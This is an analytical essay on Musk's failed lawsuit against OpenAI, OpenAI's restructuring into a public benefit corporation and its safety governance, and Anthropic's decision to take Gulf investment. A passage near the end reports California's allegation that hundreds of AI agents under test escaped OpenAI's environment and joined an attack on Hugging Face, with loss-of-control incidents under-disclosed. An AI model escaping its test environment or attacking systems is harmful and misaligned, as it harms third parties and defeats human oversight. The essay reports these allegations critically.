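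On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk had testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. The jury also had evidence that he received the 2018 term sheet and that he wrote publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

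The court did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jurors answered only questions about time limits, as The Decoder reported from the verdict form. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that they made no finding on whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He also wrote that the two men had without question stolen a charity. An appeal limited to the deadline would not settle that claim.

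### Opposing lawyers and selected quotations

Lawyers search thousands of pages for the few that hurt the other side. Suppose that a founder who cares mainly about a mission mentions getting rich in 2% of journal entries, and one who cares mainly about money does so in 20%. An observer who opened the journal at random would be ten times as likely to find such an entry if the founder were money-minded. But if each founder kept a journal of 200 entries and a lawyer read them all, the chance of finding at least two such entries would be 91% for the mission-minded founder and nearly 100% for the other. Two such entries would therefore give a jury almost no evidence of which kind of founder wrote them. Brockman's remarks are somewhat stronger evidence than this invented example suggests, because he wrote them while he was deciding on OpenAI's structure. A count across the whole journal would still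 be better evidence than any single quotation.

Both sides also trimmed what they quoted. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of that September 2017 call, Musk asked how to get from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a b-corp or an ordinary company. OpenAI published the longer text to expose the cut, but its post left out Brockman's question about $1 billion. Each side had an incentive to correct the other's omissions, so an outsider can learn more by reading both sides' accounts than by reading only one.

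Even a complete journal would record only what Brockman felt on particular days. To show that his wish for wealth drove the decision, Musk would need evidence that the founders would have chosen differently without it. The record suggests they would still have created a for-profit arm. Musk, who was already very rich, also wanted one, and Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI's funding model could not compete with Google's. The wish for wealth more plausibly influenced the details, such as who received shares and how large a return investors could earn, but the published entries barely cover those.

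### Musk's motives by the same test

Musk's private messages are also hard to reconcile with his public case. He told jurors that he was defending a charity, but in November 2015, before OpenAI existed, he had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. In 2017 he sought a majority of the shares, and in early 2018 he wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose profits would fund it. According to OpenAI, he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and spoke of his children controlling AGI. These two claims deserve less trust than the messages from the time because they are an opponent's recollections, published during a lawsuit.

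His emails also contain evidence of sincere fear. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He had no audience to impress, and he was funding OpenAI without owning any of it. But he could fear someone else controlling AGI and also want to control it himself, and Brockman and Sutskever thought he did both.

In March 2023 Musk started xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and he sued OpenAI the following year. OpenAI attributes the lawsuit to jealousy, regret at leaving and a desire to derail a rival. But a donor who felt cheated would have sued too, and Musk's demands that the court remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure would have suited either a rival or a cheated donor. His complaint in 2020 that OpenAI had become "the opposite of open" is better evidence that he minded the change,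 because he made it more than two years before he had his own AI company to promote. He was not entirely disinterested in 2020 either, since he had left OpenAI saying that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

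## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a company with limited profits in 2019, and turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 28 October 2025. The jury in Musk's lawsuit never decided whether this betrayed the mission. But each change altered who could profit from the technology and who could overrule management. An outsider can compare those changes with the reasons OpenAI gave for them.

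### Why nonprofit status can be a credible promise

A nonprofit can make a profit, but it can't distribute that profit to the people who control it, though it may pay them reasonable salaries. The law professor Henry Hansmann identified this ban as the defining feature of a nonprofit in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). The ban is useful when donors or customers can't check what they are paying for. Someone who pays a charity to feed strangers overseas doesn't see the food arrive, but the charity's managers have less to gain from cheating than a company's owners would. OpenAI's early donors had the same difficulty, since they were paying for AI that would benefit humanity and could not easily tell whether the research served that goal.

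Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) that even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form. In their model, a founder takes payment first and decides on quality afterwards. Cutting quality saves money but causes the founder discomfort or harms their reputation. The founder of an ordinary company keeps the whole saving. A nonprofit's founder can enjoy it only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, and a dollar of perks is worth only a fraction d of a dollar in cash. If b is the founder's personal loss, in dollars, from withholding one unit of quality, the founder of an ordinary company improves quality until the next unit costs b. A nonprofit's founder continues until it costs b/d, which is more because d is less than 1.

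Suppose that careful work costs $200 and careless work $100, that customers would pay $450 for careful work and $200 for careless work, and that the founder dislikes cheating as much as losing $60. The founder of an ordinary company would cheat, since the $100 saved exceeds $60. Customers foresee this and pay only $200, so the founder makes $100, which is worth $40 after subtracting the discomfort of cheating. If a nonprofit's founder can take profit only as perks, worth half as much as cash, cheating gains them only $50, so they do careful work. Customers then pay $450, and the $250 profit is worth $125 to the founder, so the nonprofit is the better choice even for someone who thinks only of their own payoff.

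The promise fails if the founder can convert the nonprofit later. A founder who expects to turn the savings into cash with probability p values them at 100p + 50(1 − p) dollars, which is more than $60 when p is above 0.2. A one-in-four chance of conversion would therefore bring back the cheating, and customers who knew about that chance would refuse to pay for careful work.

So the choice of nonprofit status in 2015 is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's founders were altruistic. It did make their promises to donors and recruits more believable, which is why Brockman thought the moral high ground was useful. The harder the structure would be to undo, the more reason people had to believe those promises.

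### The capped-profit company

Donations could not cover OpenAI's growing need for computing power. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, notes that GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. In 2019 the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit gave the company some of its assets in exchange for a capped stake, and kept the right to any profit left after investors and staff had reached their caps. OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit and that the company might never make any.

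In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion.

| Value of the investor's share without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (20 times the investment) | $200 million | Nothing |
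| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap's cost to an investor depended on how likely that investor thought very large returns were. An investor might have expected a 90% chance of losing everything, a 9% chance of making 20 times the investment and a 1% chance of making 1,000 times. The $10 million stake would then be worth an average of $118 million without the cap and $28 million with it, and the other $90 million would go to the nonprofit. If the chance of the largest payoff were only 1 in 10,000, the cap would reduce the stake's average value by about 5%.

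An investor who doubted that AGI would ever arrive could accept the cap on returns and expect to lose almost nothing. OpenAI's founders did expect AGI, so they believed they were giving away most of what the company might earn. This is real evidence that they wanted something besides money in 2019, though it would be stronger if they had made the cap hard to remove.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

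In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its for-profit company to become a public benefit corporation and run the whole business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says this would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The coalition behind the statement includes Page Hedley, OpenAI's former policy and ethics adviser, and lawyers from two advocacy groups. The nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the total. The plan did not mention a majority of independent directors, or the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first.

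On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers also mentioned both offices, along with the board's deliberation and talks with civic leaders.

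Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court, so OpenAI had good reason to give way whatever its leaders wanted. The reversal is therefore better evidence of the regulators' power than of the company's wishes. The December plan is stronger evidence of those wishes, because OpenAI's leaders proposed it before the regulators had won any concessions. It is still imperfect evidence, because Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and people who expect to bargain often begin by asking for more than they need.

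Nonprofit control also benefited management, because a board with the sole power to appoint the company's directors is a good defence against an unwelcome buyer, whether or not it protects the public. Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, an offer that OpenAI's lawyers called a sham. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special powers to fend off a hostile takeover.

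### Ownership and control after October 2025

The restructuring of 28 October 2025, which OpenAI calls a recapitalisation, removed the profit caps and gave everyone ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. According to OpenAI's description of its structure at the time, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

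The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders can't calculate whether the Foundation got a fair price. Under the old structure, the Foundation reportedly owned about 2% of OpenAI and had a claim on all profits above the caps. People who expect OpenAI to become a large but ordinary technology company will conclude that the Foundation did very well, while those who expect AGI to produce almost unlimited profits may conclude that it gave up most of what it had.

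The attorneys general negotiated the rules on control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors, as can other shareholders by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support the removal, so Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation.

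A larger weakness is that, when the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board, which they were supposed to oversee. The agreement requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. It also requires annual training on keeping the two roles separate, which the PBC's own compliance chief helps provide.

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance public benefit against shareholders' returns. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, but they still balance the two on everything else, including prices and lobbying.

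The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not serve as a director. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee 13 months before the recapitalization, so it is not purely a concession to regulators. But the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) dates the state's investigation to about a year and a half before the deal, so OpenAI may already have been under scrutiny when it made the committee independent.

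### Which commitments bind

| Commitment | Where it is written | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors | The PBC's certificate of incorporation and the terms agreed with both states | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The certificate and the terms agreed with both states | The attorneys general; the Foundation can remove directors who ignore it |
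| The safety committee can halt a release | A 2024 board resolution, a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and the states' terms | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of mission or control | The agreement with California | California's attorney general |
| The PBC follows OpenAI's Charter | The states' terms, but not the certificate | The attorneys general, though how far is unclear |
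| The Foundation spends $25 billion on health and on protection against AI risks | An announcement with no timetable | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities | The company's own document | Nobody directly; Fortune (2026) describes it as voluntary |

The agreement with California lasts until both sides end it in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It gives the attorney general notice of major changes but no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have 21 days to prepare a lawsuit. The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares, and with them its control.

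Members of the public can't enforce any of these terms, although they are the charity's beneficiaries. Jennings's office says that under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". The mission's legal protection therefore depends heavily on two elected officials and their successors.

A PBC without such an agreement is much less constrained. Musk's xAI started in Nevada as a benefit corporation, but it had no charitable assets to protect, so attorneys general did not have the same leverage over it. CNBC, citing state records, reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. OpenAI's lawyers still called it a PBC in their letter of May 2025, so if CNBC is right, xAI had given up a public commitment a year earlier without even its opponent in court noticing. This is only slight evidence about Musk's motives, since the status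 had never required much of xAI, but it is in some tension with his complaint about OpenAI's structure.

### The coalition's case and OpenAI's reply

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December plan. It particularly values the safety committee's power to halt a release and the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. Its main regret is the loss of two protections covering AGI. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded it. That left open the possibility that OpenAI would build AGI and decide not to sell it. The coalition argues that the commercial arm, which OpenAI created in 2019 to pay for the mission, has become an end in itself.

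The coalition's other objections are about incentives, and would apply even if every director were sincere. The PBC's board decides for itself which directors count as independent. The warrant pays off only if the share price rises tenfold in time, which could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The Foundation could also avoid funding research that might expose faults in OpenAI's models.

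Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen takes a harsher view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him as calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The old board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is an obvious possible counterexample, but it was reversed within days, which tends to support Weissman's conclusion.

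OpenAI's fullest defence is a letter its lawyers wrote in May 2025. The letter replies to a petition from a different coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, but covers much of the same ground. The lawyers denied that OpenAI was converting a charity, since the nonprofit would still exist and stay in charge. They compared the nonprofit to the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. They also quoted the former employees' brief in Musk's case as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission, although the employees wrote that brief to oppose the restructuring OpenAI planned next.

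The most important claim by OpenAI's lawyers is that many potential investors had turned the company down because its capped interests were hard to understand, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year and Google $75 billion. Lying to a regulator during an investigation would be risky, so the lawyers' account of what investors wanted is fairly credible. Their complaint that critics were echoing OpenAI's competitors deserves less weight because, although it may be true of Musk, it doesn't address the critics' arguments.

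### The new structure in practice

The clearest test of the Foundation's power would be whether the safety committee could stop a release that management wanted, but no clear public example has emerged. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said his four-person panel looked at the full range of safety and security problems, not only existential threats, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a model.

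OpenAI slowed the release of two models in 2026. In August it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it expanded testing and paused some internal work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it had not quite met the bar. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes that delay to worries among OpenAI's researchers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives approve or reject safeguards and the committee oversees their decisions, so both delays could have happened without an order from the committee.

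A committee's veto can work even if the committee never uses it, because managers who expect a refusal may not ask for approval. From outside, that committee looks the same as one that approves everything. Not For Private Gain asked for full-time committee staff and written records of the committee's reasons at the time of each decision, both of which would help to tell the two kinds of committee apart.

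Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 is more encouraging. Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training models from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes him as saying that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably have chosen someone else. But OpenAI needed someone credible, because the appointment came during a safety scandal and about seven weeks before the deadline to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board.

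OpenAI has also moved towards a stock market listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported on 8 June that the company had confidentially submitted draft papers but had not decided on timing. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (CBS News, 2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. A listing would bring in shareholders who never agreed to put the mission first, and issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation would still have the right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares.

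California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, barely a year after Bonta had agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The lawsuit followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI took part in the attack over two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped their test environment. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

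Bonta is suing both the Foundation and the PBC. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, so he did not need OpenAI's charitable status to sue. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring misled the public. If a court agrees, OpenAI will face legal consequences for promises that nobody could enforce directly.

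The complaint blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The incidents alone can't prove this claim about motive, since a company racing to build AGI for humanity's sake might cut the same corners. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 would be stronger evidence if it holds up in court, because an organisation that exists to serve the public should want the public to know. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta has his own interest in suing, since he had approved the restructuring and would look careless if he did nothing.

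### Three explanations for the restructuring

OpenAI says it restructured because it needed capital to pursue its mission. This explanation best fits 2019, when the company raised money while capping returns and keeping a nonprofit in charge, as people who valued the mission but couldn't afford it might do. It fits the December 2024 plan less well, because OpenAI later kept nonprofit control and still reached a valuation of $852 billion. Investors evidently did not need the nonprofit to give up control or, as Weissman might say, they saw that its control was too weak to worry about.

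A second possibility is that investors and staff wanted uncapped returns. This best explains the end of the caps, and the lawyers practically concede in their letter that investors played a part. It doesn't conflict with OpenAI's explanation, since a mission-driven company that needs money must offer terms investors will accept. The two explanations differ on how much the nonprofit should have received, because managers who cared mainly about the mission would have wanted it to get as much as possible for giving up its claim on profits above the caps. The reported offer of 9% to 19% rose to 26% while two attorneys general were examining the deal. If the early reports were accurate, someone at OpenAI was willing to let the nonprofit accept less.

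The attempt to end nonprofit control makes most sense if motives differed within the company. Executives who had seen a nonprofit board dismiss Altman in 2023 had a reason to end its control, whether they cared about money, the mission or their jobs. Researchers who had joined because of the nonprofit had a reason to keep it in control, and some former employees said so in court. No published document shows which of these motives led to the December plan. The board's minutes and its correspondence with investors from the autumn of 2024 would be the best evidence.

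## Anthropic's 2025 memo on taking Gulf investment

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, and explained why. WIRED obtained the message. Because Amodei gave his reasons for the compromise before the money arrived, outsiders can compare them with what the company did next.

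### The refusal of Saudi money

Amodei had argued in a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Otherwise, he wrote, authoritarian states might overpower democracies or use AI to abuse their own people. The Gulf monarchies are not democracies, and Anthropic had already rejected one of them as an investor.

In March 2024, bankers were selling the 8% of Anthropic that belonged to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The Block relayed a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that its executives cited national security.

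Anthropic gave up very little by refusing, so the refusal is a weaker costly signal than it appears. The stake was worth more than $1 billion, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explained that the proceeds would go to FTX's customers, so Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer without losing any funding. They may have annoyed a rich government that could have invested later, but a profit-driven company with plenty of other interested investors could have accepted that risk too.

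Anthropic did not keep out all Gulf investors either. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, reports that a UAE investment firm later bought part of FTX's stake in the company. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic first ruled out money from the region on security and moral grounds, then backtracked. The reports from 2024 support the claim that it ruled out such money only for Saudi Arabia, so Anthropic did change course in 2025, but by less than Semafor's account suggests.

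### Amodei's reasoning

Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East. He applied the stay-at-the-frontier argument to this money, writing that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that the investment would enrich dictators and called this "a real downside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

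He then distinguished owning shares from controlling computing infrastructure. An investor with a "purely financial" stake collects a return but has no say in what the company does. A government with the largest data centres on its soil could seize them or threaten to cut them off, and Amodei regarded that power as too dangerous to give an authoritarian state. Anthropic would therefore accept Gulf investment but not put its data centres in the Gulf.

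Amodei doubted that the line would be easy to hold. An investor with no formal rights can still have what he called soft power, because a company that hopes for more of its money in the next round will hesitate to offend it. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums unless it agreed to "some of these other things".

Amodei's last argument was that AI companies were in a race to the bottom, gaining an advantage by getting closer and closer to Gulf governments. Kurko notes that a state-owned UAE investor had backed OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project in January 2025, and that Musk and Altman joined President Trump's tour of the region in May, while Anthropic was absent. Because the industry had failed to hold back together, Amodei thought Anthropic could not be expected to hold back alone. It would try to make up some of the lost ground while "remaining less objectionable"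 than its rivals.

### When it is consistent to want a ban and take the money

Amodei's last argument describes a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma. It isn't hypocritical to favour a rule for everyone but decline to follow it alone. For example, a government may want a disarmament treaty but keep its weapons until its neighbours sign.

Whether this defence fits Anthropic depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. The invented scores below compare a company that sincerely wants Gulf money kept out of AI with an opportunist that only claims to.

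| Outcome | Score for a sincere company | Score for an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes Gulf money | 10 | 8 |
| Only this company takes it | 7 | 10 |
| Everyone takes it | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone except this company takes it | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would vote for a ban, since each prefers the first outcome to the third. Both would also take the money if their rivals had, since a payoff of 5 is better than 3 or 2. They differ only if the rivals refuse. The sincere company would then refuse too, because 10 is better than 7, while the opportunist would take the money to gain a lead. Game theorists call the sincere company's situation an assurance game, because it will refuse if it is assured that the others will too. The opportunist is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it will refuse only if someone forces it to.

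By July 2025 Anthropic's rivals were already taking Gulf money, so either kind of company would have reached the memo's conclusion. The 2024 refusal was a better test, but Anthropic gave up too little for it to settle the matter. A company could show which kind it was by making a binding public promise to refuse Gulf money for as long as named competitors also refused it.

The defence also depends on why the money is objectionable. If the worry is about consequences, a lone refusal may achieve little, since the fund can invest in a competitor instead. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If the objection is that it is wrong to make a dictator richer, a rival's willingness to take the money doesn't justify taking it. Refusing on that ground would be a commitment in Sen's sense, but the memo treats making a dictator richer as a downside to weigh.

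### Why the same reasoning could excuse almost anything

Most of Amodei's argument would apply to decisions other than taking Gulf money. It requires only that rivals are doing something, that doing it helps a company stay at the frontier, and that the world is better off with that company there. A developer could use the same premises to justify shorter safety tests, a looser policy on military customers or a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

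Suppose that a place at the frontier is worth 8 points to a company's mission and that each compromise sets the mission back by 1. The company accepts each new compromise because losing 1 point is better than losing 8. Its rivals do the same, so nobody gets ahead. After ten rounds it has lost 10 points to keep something worth 8, though each decision was sensible at the time. If it had foreseen all ten, it would have done better to refuse at the start.

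A limit fixed in advance can prevent this, and Amodei named one when he ruled out control of infrastructure. But his reasoning could also justify moving that limit. If OpenAI trained its best models cheaply in the Gulf and pulled ahead, Amodei could make much the same argument for Anthropic to follow. He could fairly answer that a new data centre adds to a government's power over AI, whereas refusing its investment mostly changes which company's shares it owns. That answer would be weaker if the government already hosted several of his competitors' data centres.

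Anthropic's position on slowing down has a similar structure. The company published its prospectus in October 2026, before its stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

### What happened next

If Amodei meant what he wrote, we would expect Anthropic to have kept Gulf investors away from its board and its computing, continued to support policies they might dislike, and relied on them less once it had enough money from elsewhere. Failure to do any one of these would be evidence that he didn't mean it.

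Soon after the memo, in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that the company had previously ignored. Anthropic listed MGX among the joint leaders of its February 2026 round and named it again in May (Anthropic, 2026). The May announcement left out Qatar's fund, but Darasha reported on the business news site Zawya that the fund had taken part in all three rounds. According to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026), MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

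| Date | Amount raised | Valuation or price | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
| November 2026 (public offering) | About $81 billion, before extra shares | $83 a share | MGX |

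Amodei was right that the investments would enrich the Gulf's rulers. Every $100 million that Qatar invested in September 2025 was worth roughly $450 million by May 2026, allowing for the new shares sold in later rounds. MGX told Bloomberg that its unrealised gain had reached about $20 billion on 19 November.

None of the three funding announcements mentions a board seat for a Gulf investor, and the voting rules would make one hard to win. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that shareholders elect three of the seven directors, and that a special share gives the founders 50.1% of that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. So no outside investor can choose a director without the support of the founders or the trust. These rules fit the memo, but founders who cared only about money or power would also want to keep outsiders from choosing directors, so the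 rules are weak evidence of motive.

None of Anthropic's known large computing deals puts its data centres in the Gulf. The May announcement lists agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, will pay for new sites in the United States.

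Anthropic has passed up an option that other companies are considering. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) describes Silicon Valley companies exploring computing abroad, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE keen to host it. But the region also became much less attractive for reasons unrelated to democracy. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes attacks on data centres there, so a company that cared only about keeping its servers running might also have stayed away.

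Amodei's distinction between shares and infrastructure has also become harder to draw. MGX owns part of SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, a large American operator. A stake in a supplier gives far less power than hosting the machines, but a Gulf government's fund now has a financial interest in both categories.

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, notes that in 2025 Anthropic defended strict limits on chip exports that irked Nvidia and Microsoft. In May 2026, the month of MGX's second announced investment, Anthropic published a policy paper that again called for democracies to lead in AI. So there is no sign that it has openly retreated from its earlier position. But Gulf investors' soft power would show mainly in what Anthropic chose not to say, and the paper concentrated on China rather than the Gulf. That focus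 is easy to explain without Gulf influence, since China has its own frontier developers. Anthropic's response to a proposal for very large chip exports to the UAE would be better evidence of whether the investment affects its policy positions.

The memo looks weakest on whether Anthropic needed the money. While the company was still in talks with Qatar's fund, Verdict reported that the September round would raise up to $5 billion, and it raised $13 billion. The three private rounds together brought in $108 billion, much of it from American and Asian investors. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, nearly twice the $70.7 billion of commitments that Zinner says fall due in the year after September 2026. The public offering reportedly drew orders for almost seven times the shares available.

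Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how easy fundraising would become, and with about $900 billion of long-term commitments, Anthropic can still argue that it needs every source of capital. Yet it kept accepting Gulf investment as alternatives multiplied, as an ordinary business would, when a reluctant one would have had some reason to stop. The November purchase matters least here because anyone can buy a listed company's shares, whereas in May Anthropic could choose its investors. Neither Anthropic nor the funds disclosed how much each Gulf investor put in. Anthropic could probably have replaced small sums, but large ones would give more reason for Amodei's worry about soft power.

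### The Intercept's criticism

In June 2026 The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* accused the company of a double standard. The May policy paper warned against authoritarian governments in general but did not mention that Abu Dhabi's rulers owned part of Anthropic. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, and journalists and researchers have linked him to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. Internet records suggested that staff at MGX and G42, an Emirati AI company that Tahnoon also chairs, could use Claude.

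Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's arguments look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. He attributed the company's nationalist language to a wish to avoid regulation. Anthropic declined to comment.

The charge of selective concern is fair, because a company that warns the public about authoritarian AI should expect to explain why it sells shares to a government that uses AI for surveillance. The accusation of secrecy is less fair, because Anthropic named MGX in both of its 2026 funding announcements. The Intercept acknowledges that the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited. The later $20 billion gain suggests that the stake isn't trivial, though the stake is far smaller than Amazon's and Google's, which are each more than 13%.

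Tokson's conclusion about motive goes further than the evidence. Someone who sincerely feared Chinese dominance could accept Emirati money to help prevent it, which is roughly what Amodei told his staff. Tokson's explanation also fits poorly with Amodei's September 2026 call for slower, more tightly regulated AI development, reported in TradeArabia's *Anthropic CEO calls for slower AI race, stronger regulation* (2026).

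Anthropic's silence is harder to defend than its decision. Amodei had already given employees a reasoned answer, but The Intercept's readers had to learn his reasons from a leak. He dismissed the expected accusations of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who misunderstood the issues.

### What a leaked memo can establish

Internal messages are usually more candid than press releases. No communications department would have approved the sentence about bad people benefiting, or the description of some critics as "very stupid". These remarks embarrassed Amodei, which makes it likely that he believed them. They also show that he had noticed the conflict with his public position.

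But he was still writing for an audience. Anthropic's researchers are hard to replace, and many joined because of its mission, so he needed them to accept the decision. Admitting a decision's drawbacks is a good way to persuade sceptical colleagues, whether or not those drawbacks trouble the writer. He could also expect the memo to leak, since he was writing to the whole company and was already predicting how outsiders would react. Private notes such as Greg Brockman's journal are therefore better evidence of what their author wanted.

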